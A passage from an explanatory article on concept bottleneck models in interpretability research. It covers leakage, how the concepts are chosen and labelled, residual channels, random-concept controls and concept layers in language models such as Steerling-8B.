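| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce performance, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. This is a favourable case, because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, even the joint model was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. An ordinary network that also predicted the attributes as a side task had an error of only 16.2 per cent, so the attribute labels were useful, and the loss came from making the model base its answer only on the predicted attributes.

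The bottleneck reduced error when backgrounds changed between training and testing. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The joint model's error was 48.2 per cent, compared with 62.7 per cent for the ordinary network. Because several species share each attribute, it appears against many backgrounds in training, and the model is less likely to confuse it with any one of them.

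They simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded labels. Correcting two concepts lowered the knee error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups to get a large gain. The bird result is optimistic because it assumes that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike.

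The independent model benefited most from corrections because its f had learned from true concept labels, which are what a correction supplies. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the others on the X-rays. A joint knee model with λ set to 0.01 instead of 1 got slightly worse when its concepts were corrected, because its concept values had drifted away from the labels. Replacing the small three-layer f with a single weighted sum also made corrections less effective, although accuracy without corrections was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain why. An engineer who wants a correctable model therefore has to test how it performs with corrections.

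### Choosing concepts and detecting them

Labeling the concepts in every training example is the most direct way to supply them, and the most expensive. Knab and colleagues separate two steps that this labeling combines: deciding which concepts to use and what they mean, and linking each concept to patterns in the input. Top-down methods choose the concepts and then learn to detect them, while bottom-up methods find recurring patterns and then name them.

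#### CAVs on a finished network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the concept layer from concept activation vectors. They leave the network unchanged, train a linear SVM for each concept on 50 pairs of images, and compute

value of concept i = (a · vᵢ) / ‖vᵢ‖²

where *a* is the photo's activation near the end of the network and vᵢ is the SVM's weight vector. With the vector (3, 4) from the earlier stripes example, an activation of (4, 2) has the value 20/25 = 0.8. A new linear layer, with a penalty that keeps most weights at or near zero, then predicts the class from these values.

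The example images can come from another dataset, so nobody has to label the training data with concepts. On the bird dataset, a model like Koh and colleagues' needed about 20 times as many annotations to reach similar accuracy. The loss in accuracy depends on the list of concepts. With eight dermatological concepts, a skin-cancer classifier scored 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. On a second collection of skin images, the score fell from 0.821 to 0.736, though Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe this as a match. With 170 general concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, fell from 70.1 to 52.0 per cent.

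All the doubts about CAVs also apply to a bottleneck built from them. The skin concepts came from derm7pt, the same dataset from which Nicolson and colleagues got medical vectors they didn't trust. A misnamed vector in a bottleneck does affect the answer, so its reported contribution is correct but has the wrong label.

If the network is CLIP's image encoder, the analyst can skip the photos and use CLIP's vector for the word "stripes" as the concept vector. Doing this with 527 concepts from a public knowledge graph raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 60.0 per cent. CLIP is good at everyday concepts such as "thorns" but less reliable on specialist ones such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

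#### A language model's list

Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) automate both jobs in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, and their method works with any image network. They prompt GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things that often appear around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then filter out long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts too close to a class name, and concepts that CLIP does not match well to any training images.

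"Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models" uses CLIP to train one neuron for each concept. CLIP scores how well each training image matches the concept's description, and the neuron's activations on the same images give a second list of scores. The method standardises both lists, cubes every entry, and adjusts the neuron's weights to maximise the cosine similarity between the lists. Cubing makes the strongest matches count most, since standardised scores of 2 and 0.5 become 8 and 0.125. The method drops any concept whose similarity on new images stays below 0.45, then trains a last layer to predict the class from the remaining concepts, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

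The whole process takes between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics processor. The table compares the concept bottleneck model's accuracy with that of the original network and with that of a version of the original that has an equally sparse last layer.

| Dataset | Original network | Original, sparse last layer | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
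| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| Birds | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

Even with only thirty weights per class, a prediction can be hard to interpret because it depends on how the logits of all the classes compare. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) counted the concepts that could influence a classification across all classes, and found 4,238 out of 4,521 in the label-free ImageNet model.

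#### Concepts found inside the network

A list of concepts written in advance may include some that the network doesn't represent and omit others that it does. Schrodi and colleagues avoid this by decomposing the network's activations into a set of recurring patterns. A gate then subtracts a learned threshold from each pattern's value and sets negative results to zero, so most patterns are zero for any one image. On ImageNet, an average of 21 of the 3,000 patterns remained per image, and accuracy was 79.0 per cent, compared with 78.1 for a label-free bottleneck and 80.9 for the original network. But the patterns are numbered rather than named, so someone has to work out what each one responds to, such as the blade of a chainsaw for pattern 1985.

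De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, add the names automatically, in a design called M-CBM. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation *a* as a list h in which few entries are above zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where â is the rebuilt activation and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the entries of h. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second pushes entries to zero. Ideally each entry then responds to one concept.

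For each entry, the language model GPT-4.1 receives ten images that strongly activate the entry, with the relevant region highlighted, and ten that don't, and proposes a name. Because the name is only a guess about what the entry responds to, De Santis and colleagues train a new concept layer instead of using the autoencoder as one. They train it on labels from GPT-4.1, which marks each concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

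They also compare models that use the same number of concepts per prediction, on average. To count the concepts in a prediction, they add up the absolute contributions, largest first, until the sum reaches 95 per cent of the total. The table gives the accuracy of models that need five concepts on average.

| | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
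| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

Under this limit, the label-free bottleneck's accuracy on birds falls from about 74 to 58 per cent, which means that much of its usual accuracy comes from many small contributions that nobody would read.

A short list of contributions makes errors easier to trace. In one skin image, M-CBM wrongly predicted basal cell carcinoma because of a high value for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that value to zero corrected the diagnosis. Some concept names look wrong, however. Those for ordinary moles included skin tones, probably because the highlighting led GPT-4.1 to describe the skin around the mole.

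Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, shorten the list of concepts. They train an ordinary classifier as a teacher, then add autoencoder entries one at a time, each time choosing the entry whose activations best match the part of the teacher's output that the earlier entries leave unexplained. On news articles, about 94 concepts gave 90.4 per cent accuracy, the same as a linear classifier on all 31,477 active entries. The teacher reached 90.5 per cent.

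The final model can also stop before using every concept. It classified a gorilla with 90 per cent confidence after two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95 per cent for a polar bear. Stammer and colleagues warn that the method copies any shortcut the teacher uses. They name the concepts with an automated agent that edits images to test its guesses, and recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts.

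#### The same birds, five bottlenecks

The bird photos allow a rough comparison, because all five methods reported results on them.

| Source of concepts | Order | Bottleneck | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, joint training | Top-down | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| CAVs | Top-down | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| Language model and CLIP | Top-down | 74.3% | 76.7% |
| Unnamed patterns with a gate | Bottom-up | 74.6% | 76.7% |
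| M-CBM, five concepts | Bottom-up | 73.7% | 76.7% |

The CAV method is better described as top-down, because somebody has to choose and name a concept before collecting examples of it, although Knab and colleagues list the method as bottom-up.

Every bottleneck lost between 2 and 3 points of accuracy compared with the network it started from, so accuracy on this task gives little reason to prefer one source of concepts over another. Oikarinen and colleagues present their 74.3 per cent as a large improvement over the 59.6 they quote for the CAV method, but the CAV method started from a network that scored only 61.2.

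### How good machine-made labels are

The sources differ much more in whether a concept's value matches its name. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) had three models label images that people had already labelled with the same list of concepts. The models were CLIP, the object detector Grounding DINO, and LLaVA-Phi3, a small language model that accepts images. The table gives each model's precision (how often its labels were right) and recall (how much of the human labelling it reproduced).

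| | Computer-drawn shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO's bird labels could replace human ones for many purposes, but its labels for simple coloured shapes were poor. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawings were too unlike the photos these models had learned from. A labeller that works on one dataset may fail on the next, so an engineer should compare a sample of its labels with human ones.

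They then trained bottlenecks on the different labels. The next table gives each model's F1 score for its answers and area under the ROC curve for its concepts. The area under the ROC curve measures how well a concept's value ranks images with the concept above images without it.

| | Shapes: answer / concepts | Faces: answer / concepts | Birds: answer / concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
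| Label-free (CLIP) | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO labels | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

On the usual scale for ranking, guessing scores 0.5, so averages such as 0.25 are hard to interpret literally, and the order of the models is more trustworthy than the numbers. Label-free bottlenecks were about as accurate as those trained with human labels, although their concepts were far worse. On the faces, where the task was to tell men from women, they were slightly more accurate. Leakage lets a model answer accurately even when its concepts are poor, so a bottleneck's accuracy is no evidence that its concepts match their names.

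Current image-reading models are much stronger than LLaVA-Phi3 and would probably make better labels, though M-CBM's results don't establish this. Its concept layer scored 0.90 for birds and 0.81 for skin lesions on the same kind of ranking measure, but those scores were measured against GPT-4.1's own labels. They show that the labels were consistent enough to learn, which De Santis and colleagues acknowledge doesn't prove them correct.

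### Concept embeddings

A single number per concept is a narrow channel, since "striped chest = 1" doesn't record whether the stripes are bold or faint. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, widen it by using a list of numbers for each concept. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, describe the mechanism. For each concept the network computes two vectors from the input, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p. It then mixes them:

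ĉ = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

The mixed vectors of all the concepts go to f, usually a linear layer. A person can correct a concept by setting p to 1 or 0. These models predict more accurately than plain bottlenecks, but their weights are harder to interpret because c⁺ and c⁻ differ from photo to photo.

Suppose f has the weights (1, −0.5) for the two numbers of "striped chest". Two photos both have p = 0.1 and c⁻ = (0, −1), but c⁺ is (2, 1) for the first and (1, 3) for the second. Correcting p to 1 raises the concept's contribution from 0.6 to 1.5 in the first photo, but lowers it from 0.4 to −0.5 in the second. In the plain bottleneck, the contribution of "striped chest" was always 3 times its value.

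Researchers have identified some of what else the vectors contain. Hill and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors and found finer concepts that nobody had labelled. For instance, a vector for "contains vegetables" may distinguish onions from carrots. Hill's group then used the finer concepts as labels for a second model, in which a person can correct either "vegetables" or "onions".

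The extra content isn't always useful. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a concept embedding model's vectors for bird photos changed noticeably when only the background was changed. The vectors for one concept also varied a lot between photos that all showed it. To address this, they train a separate vector to absorb irrelevant content such as the background, and pull each concept's "present" vectors towards their average. This makes the concept more consistent but removes some of the freedom that embeddings were meant to provide.

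### Residual channels

A residual channel keeps one number per concept and adds a path around the concept layer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues first train the concept part, freeze it, and then train a second linear layer r on the network's activation *a* to supply what is missing:

logit = f(concept values) + r(a)

On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 52.0 to 68.0 per cent, close to the original network's 70.1. On the second skin collection, it raised the score from 0.736 to 0.801, compared with 0.821 for the original.

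The concepts' contributions remain exact, but they no longer explain the whole prediction. Suppose the bird model from the worked example has a residual of −3 for this photo, partly because the network failed to detect the stripes. The correction still adds 2.7, raising the logit from −3.65 to −0.95, but the probability reaches only 0.28 instead of 0.89 because the residual still reflects the missed stripes. Koh and colleagues anticipated that a side path from input to answer would make it impossible to change one concept in isolation. They suggested a penalty to stop the side path from using information about the named concepts.

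Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that their residual mostly changed predictions that the concept part had got wrong and left confident ones alone. They acknowledge that the residual may dominate when the list of concepts is poor. Because they train the concept part first, anyone can switch off the residual and measure how well the concepts perform alone. On CIFAR-100, the residual, which has no named concepts, adds 16 points of accuracy.

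## Checking that a bottleneck's concepts carry only what their names say

Even without a residual channel, a concept's value can carry information about the answer that isn't part of the concept's meaning. This is called leakage, and because it has no separate path, it can't be switched off the way a residual channel can.

### How 0.51 and 0.49 can identify a species

Suppose a bottleneck model has a single concept, "striped chest", and has to distinguish two equally common bird species. Half the birds of each species have stripes, so stripes are no help. The chest is also hard to see in the photos, so the best estimate for every bird is 0.5. But the concept network g outputs 0.51 for every bird of species A and 0.49 for every bird of species B. If the second stage f computes

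logit for A = 1000 × (value − 0.5)

the logits are 10 and −10, and the model identifies the species with over 99.99 per cent confidence. A person who looks at the concept values sees only that the model is unsure about stripes.

Joint training encourages this leak. With the usual logarithmic penalty, moving the values from 0.5 to 0.51 and 0.49 raises the average concept penalty from 0.6931 to 0.6933 and lowers the penalty for wrong answers from 0.69 to almost zero. The concept penalty's weight λ would have to be above 3,000 for the change to raise the total penalty. Graded values make the leak possible because a number between 0 and 1 can carry far more information than a yes or a no.

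Leakage also means that correcting a concept's value can make the model's prediction wrong. A birdwatcher who gets a closer look at a bird of species B sees stripes and changes the stripes value from 0.49 to 1. The logit rises from −10 to 500, and the model misidentifies the bird as species A. If the birdwatcher corrected every photo, the model would assign all striped birds to A and all plain ones to B, and its accuracy would fall from 100 to 50 per cent.

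### The experiments that exposed leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, reduced the knee X-ray model to each of its ten concepts in turn. They also trained a reference predictor on each concept's true label alone. A model that has to base its grade on one concept shouldn't do much better than this reference. The table shows root mean square errors for the arthritis grade.

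| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Reference (true labels) | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model with only the best of the ten concepts did as well as the independent model with all ten. The reference predictor for that concept had an error of 0.80. The problem is not visible in the last column, because ten true labels predict the grade far better than any of the networks did.

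Margeloiu and colleagues attribute the leakage to joint training, but their sequential models also had lower errors than the reference for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, confirmed that sequential training leaks too. Their model had to label handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so both concepts were always false. The model should have done no better than guessing, but it reached 69 per cent accuracy.

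Mahinpei and colleagues explain that the probability of "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary around 4s. The probabilities therefore order the images, and odd and even digits tend to fall in different places in that order. The second stage could use the order to tell odd digits from even ones, although nobody trained the concept network to do so.

A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. The true values of those two concepts allow at most 75 per cent accuracy, because they determine the answer only when they agree. Jointly trained models exceeded 90 per cent. Adding an unnamed value to the bottleneck to absorb the third concept didn't work reliably.

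*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could affect medicine. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the "tumour grade" value also encodes that information, a doctor who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

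### Whether the concept comes from the right part of the picture

A concept network respects locality if it predicts each concept from the part of the image where the concept lies. Locality differs from leakage, which concerns the information a predicted value carries to the next stage. A network that infers tail colour from the head violates locality, even if the predicted colour contains no more information about the species than the true colour does.

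Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by blacking out parts of images. They measured how much a concept's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when they covered the body part it describes and when they covered an unrelated part. In bird photos, the average change was 0.113 for the relevant part and 0.107 for an unrelated one. For a label-free bottleneck, the changes were 0.053 and 0.052. Black patches are unlike the images these networks were trained on, which may explain some of the effect of covering an unrelated part, but not why covering the relevant part had so little effect. In one photo, the network still predicted the tail colour with the tail covered.

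They also used drawings in which the shape in each position was independent of all the others, so the other positions couldn't help a network predict it. Even so, in seven-layer networks with perfect accuracy, an optimiser could usually change a concept's value by more than 0.9 by altering only pixels outside the concept's region. These alterations are designed to change the concept's value and are unlike natural variation, so this result is weaker evidence about ordinary photos than the covering test.

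The birds may be an unusually bad case. Koh and colleagues labelled them by species, so many concepts always appear together and training does not push a network to separate them. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested this explanation with pictures of three playing cards, where each concept was one card. When the cards came in many combinations, most concepts had 70 to 80 per cent of their positive saliency on the correct card. When only six fixed hands appeared, most concepts were not tied to their own card. For example, the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the training data gave no way to tell them apart. The network did locate the four of clubs, which appeared in two different hands.

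### Measuring leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, put the underlying problem simply. Training ensures that a value predicts its concept, but not that it contains nothing else. A leakage measure therefore has to look for the rest. The simplest comes from Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*:

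leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, c the true concept labels and ĉ the model's concept values. H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once c is known. In the two-species example, knowing about the stripes leaves one bit of uncertainty, and also knowing whether the model's value is 0.51 or 0.49 leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

To estimate the measure, an analyst trains one classifier to predict the answer from the true concept labels and another to predict it from those labels plus the model's concept values. The estimate is the difference between the two classifiers' average log loss on new examples. Makonnen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 30 levels of leakage. The estimates generally fell as leakage decreased, most consistently when the classifiers were boosted decision trees. Some estimates were negative, which the true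 quantity cannot be, so small values deserve little weight.

Parisini and colleagues measure each concept separately. Their concepts-task score compares the information about the answer in a concept's predicted value with the information in its true label. A second score does the same for pairs of concepts, to detect, for example, a "wing" value that also encodes the beak. Separate scores help find the faulty concept, but unlike the conditional formula above, they can miss leakage if a badly predicted concept loses as much legitimate information as it gains through leakage.

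Ordinary accuracy can't replace these measures. In one comparison by Parisini and colleagues, a model that passed probabilities to f and another that passed logits both predicted about 99 per cent of concepts and answers correctly. When they replaced every concept value with its true value, the logit model was 30 percentage points less accurate than a second stage trained on true labels, while the probability model lost no accuracy. The new scores clearly separated the two models, but an older measure, the oracle impurity score, did not. Across eight datasets, the correlation with this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for the concepts-task score and from −0.06 to 0.82 for the older score.

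To test for leakage, Debole and colleagues rank the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, then try to predict the answer from the lowest-ranked ones, which should reveal the least about it. If the model's values for these concepts predict the answer better than the true labels do, those values contain leaked information.

### Yes-or-no values and independent training

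Rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 removes most of the room for extra information, but it doesn't always remove the leak. In the two-species example, 0.51 becomes 1 and 0.49 becomes 0, so the values still reveal the species. Independent training solves that case because f learns from true labels, in which stripes are equally common in both species, and so gives stripes no weight. Parisini and colleagues treat models with both safeguards as free of leakage by construction, and their scores for such models were close to zero.

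Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report the accuracy of all four combinations on the bird photos.

| | Joint training | Independent training |
|---|---|---|
| Graded values | 70.8% | 63.9% |
| Yes-or-no values | 65.0% | 64.4% |

Either safeguard alone lowered accuracy by six or seven points, and using both lowered it by no more than that. The loss grows steeply when important concepts are missing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained model identified 47.6 per cent of birds correctly, while a model with 500 additional unnamed values reached 73.3 per cent.

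### The dispute over benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is therefore necessary, since few real datasets label every concept that matters. Leakage can be benign if the unnamed part of the model contains the information the concepts lack and each concept's information stays in the value that a correction changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for answers that are wrong when all the concepts are set to their true values.

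The model with 500 unnamed values used this penalty, and corrections improved its accuracy. It also relied on the concepts in much the same way as the independent model. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were on the same concepts in both models, compared with 4.5 for two independent models with different random starting points. Without the penalty, the model's overlap with the independent model was only 2.0.

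Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections. Even if a model satisfies one condition exactly and the other arbitrarily closely, correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount. Espinosa Zarlenga had already accepted that the second stage must also learn to use the concepts properly, so there is less disagreement between the two papers than their titles suggest.

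The more practical objection is that people may correct only some of the concepts. Suppose a species can have either stripes or a crest, and f computes 3 × stripes + 3 × crest − 1.5. A bird of this species has stripes but no crest, and the model predicts a crest but no stripes. The logit is 1.5, so the answer is right by luck. Correcting only the crest lowers the logit to −1.5 and makes the answer wrong. Correcting the stripes as well restores it to 1.5. A penalty applied only after full correction doesn't account for the wrong answer after the first correction. Verghese and colleagues add a penalty for any correction that increases the error, and report that the two penalties together made harmful partial corrections much rarer and milder.

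### Information penalties, captions and visual prototypes

An information bottleneck penalty limits how much the concept values reveal about the input. Galliamov and colleagues apply it to all the concepts together, while rewarding values that predict the answer. On the bird photos, the penalty raised accuracy from 70.8 to about 73 per cent with joint training and graded values, and from 64.4 to 69 per cent with both safeguards. On AwA2, a collection of animal photos, it slightly lowered accuracy for some models. Galliamov and colleagues also report less leakage, but their objective does not target it well, because a leak that identifies the species increases the reward for predicting the answer and so may remain if the penalty is weak. Almudévar and colleagues target leakage more directly by penalising each value for any information beyond its own concept.

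Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, replace the list of numbers with text. They prompt a ready-made model that accepts images to write several captions for each photo, describing colours, shapes and patterns. A program then replaces class names and broader category names with neutral terms such as "the object". A text classifier learns to predict the class from the captions alone and averages its logits over them. To find which phrases matter, they delete phrases and measure how far the logit falls.

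They call the design leakage-free by construction, because the classifier never receives the image and its training can't alter the captions. This rules out information hidden in decimals, and a person can read everything the classifier receives. But the classifier learns from generated captions, as in sequential training, so it can exploit any regularities in them. A captioning model that recognises a woodpecker may mention a red crown that is out of view, and deleting the word "woodpecker" doesn't remove the mention of the crown. A reviewer should therefore check captions against the photos. The design also has to run a large captioning model on every new image.

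Visual prototypes help show where in an image a concept responds. In ProtoPNet, each similarity score comes with a patch of a training photo, so the concept has a reference picture as well as a name. Cagliyan and colleagues mention two related designs. DCBM defines its concepts as image regions, and OCB ties them to whole objects. Seeing the matched region helps a person notice when a "tail" concept responds to heads. Seeing it doesn't prevent leakage, because similarity scores of 4.6 and 4.5 can identify two species just as 0.51 and 0.49 can. Each cell in the network's grid may also contain information from pixels outside the patch shown.

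### When meaningless concepts work just as well

Even without a hidden channel, a model can be accurate because of how many concepts it has. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this with images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. They drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values and defined each "concept" as the side of a boundary an image fell on. The table shows how well these concepts predicted whether a digit was even.

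| Random concepts | Yes-or-no labels | Predicted graded values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The middle column shows that yes-or-no answers to enough meaningless questions narrow down the image. The last column adds the leakage from graded values.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in recent designs. They replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", or with terms from Roman law, and trained bottlenecks to recognise 100 kinds of object. Accuracy stayed above 85 per cent, about the same as with relevant concepts.

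This happens because many current models, including label-free bottlenecks and those built from CAVs, compute both the concepts and the answer as weighted sums. Suppose the network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and two nonsense concepts have the values a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. The last layer can produce the logit 3a₁ + a₂ by adding twice the first concept to the second. If there are as many non-redundant concepts as activations, the last layer can reproduce any linear classifier on those activations, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 activations before ResNet-50's last layer. Their claim that such models bypass the bottleneck entirely is too strong for a model with only a few dozen concepts.

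Their remedy is to compute the concepts with a small network that includes a non-linear step, so that the two layers no longer merge into one. Accuracy with meaningless concepts then fell by about 25 points, to near 60 per cent. Guessing among 100 classes would give 1 per cent, so the remedy reduces the problem without solving it. The non-linear model was also less accurate with relevant concepts. It reached 82.3 per cent, or 85.5 per cent after learning from an ordinary linear classifier, which scored 91.3 per cent. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the improved version for leakage.

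They also propose a check to run before training. For each image, a model that matches images with text scores all the concepts, and the analyst converts the top 100 scores into shares and computes their entropy. The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and 4.61 when all the shares are equal. For the 100 kinds of object, the entropy averaged 3.66 with relevant concepts, 4.50 with Roman law concepts and 4.57 with random strings. For the birds, the figures were 4.31, 4.49 and 4.55, so the check separates good lists from bad ones less clearly there.

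The random-concept control is more informative. An analyst replaces the concepts with an equal number of meaningless ones, keeps everything else the same, retrains several times and compares the accuracies. For models trained on human labels, random boundaries like those of Mahinpei and colleagues can stand in for the concepts. If accuracy hardly changes, the original model's accuracy is no evidence that its concepts contributed through their meaning. A large gap is encouraging but doesn't show that each concept is named correctly, since swapping the labels "striped" and "spotted" throughout a finished model would leave its accuracy unchanged.

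### The tests in order

These tests need true concept labels for at least a sample of images, so a reviewer of a label-free model should label some by hand.

1. Run the random-concept control. If meaningless concepts do as well, the claim that the model reasons through its concepts has no support, and the design needs changing before further tests are worthwhile.
2. Train a predictor on the true concept labels alone. If the bottleneck model is more accurate, it uses something else. If it isn't, retrain both with one or two concepts, because a full set can hide the excess, as it did with the knee X-rays.
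3. Estimate the leakage for each concept and look first at those with the highest scores. Rounding their values and retraining f shows how much accuracy depended on the decimals.
4. Cover the part of the image that a concept describes, then an unrelated part of similar size. Similar changes in the concept's value mean that the name is misleading about where the evidence lies.
5. Correct concepts one at a time, in small groups and all together, leaving any residual channel unchanged. Count how often a correct answer becomes wrong, since an improvement in average accuracy can hide these cases.

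## Building concept layers into language models

A concept bottleneck for bird photos uses one list of attributes and gives one answer per photo. A language model makes a new prediction for every token (a word or part of a word), choosing from a vocabulary that may have 100,000 entries, and each prediction needs its own explanation. The relevant concepts also change from sentence to sentence. Any list will omit some of them, however long it is, and few people would think to include the spelling of a surname or the rhythm of a sentence. These gaps make the model's text worse unless it also has a residual channel.

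### Sense vectors and earlier concept layers

Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, don't use a list of concepts. As Gao and colleagues describe them, each word in the vocabulary has several learned "sense vectors" that stay the same in every context. A transformer uses the context to give each sense vector a weight of zero or more, and the weighted sum determines the next word. Suppose one sense vector of "bank" adds 2 to the logit for "loan" at a weight of 1. It would add 1.6 in a sentence about mortgages where its weight is 0.8, but only 0.2 in a sentence about a river where its weight is 0.1. Editing that vector changes one meaning of "bank" wherever the word occurs. But a sum can't easily represent meanings that interact, and an ordinary opaque transformer still computes the weights.

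CB-LLM, a concept bottleneck language model from 2025, has named concepts and a parallel unnamed path. Adversarial training removes information about the concepts from the unnamed path. CB-LLM's concept lists were short and task-specific, such as "sport" and "business" for sorting news articles. CoCoMix, also from 2025, takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder. The model learns to predict these concepts along with the next token, and inserts the predicted concept vectors among its own hidden states. Gao and colleagues note that most designs of this kind had been tried only at small or moderate scale.

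### Atlas, a library of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs built a much larger model, with 8 billion parameters. Its release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), dates from February, and Madsen and colleagues followed with a technical report in June. No existing concept list was broad enough for general text, so they first built one, called Atlas, in three stages:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens (256 for mathematics and code). Mistral-Small-3.1, an existing language model, tagged each chunk with its topic, purpose, tone and minor details. This produced 14 million different tags.
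2. They grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" could fall together. They discarded about 17,000 clusters that Mistral scored as incoherent, had it name and describe the rest, and merged near-duplicates. With some fixed labels for tone, demographic references and safety-related topics, the final list has 33,732 entries.
3. They trained a smaller network to predict a chunk's concepts and ran it on 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

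The labels are rough. Mistral rated how strongly each label applied to its chunk on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the original tags an average of 3.62 and the smaller network's predictions an average of 2.94. A 3 meant "moderately present", and Madsen and colleagues counted a 2 as a success.

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so they also tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest lift:

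lift = frequency of the word in chunks with the concept / frequency of the word in all chunks

If "verdict" makes up 0.2 per cent of the words in chunks about trials and 0.01 per cent of all words, its lift is 20. Nine people saw only these word lists, named each list and rated its coherence. They recognised a concept in 55 per cent of their responses, were undecided in 27 per cent and found the list incoherent in 17 per cent.

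Eight people then rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.72 or less for the names of similar but different concepts. This is good evidence that most Atlas names suit the text they label. The raters saw nothing from inside Steerling, so the study doesn't test whether the model's value for "criminal trials" responds to criminal trials.

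### Splitting a logit into concepts

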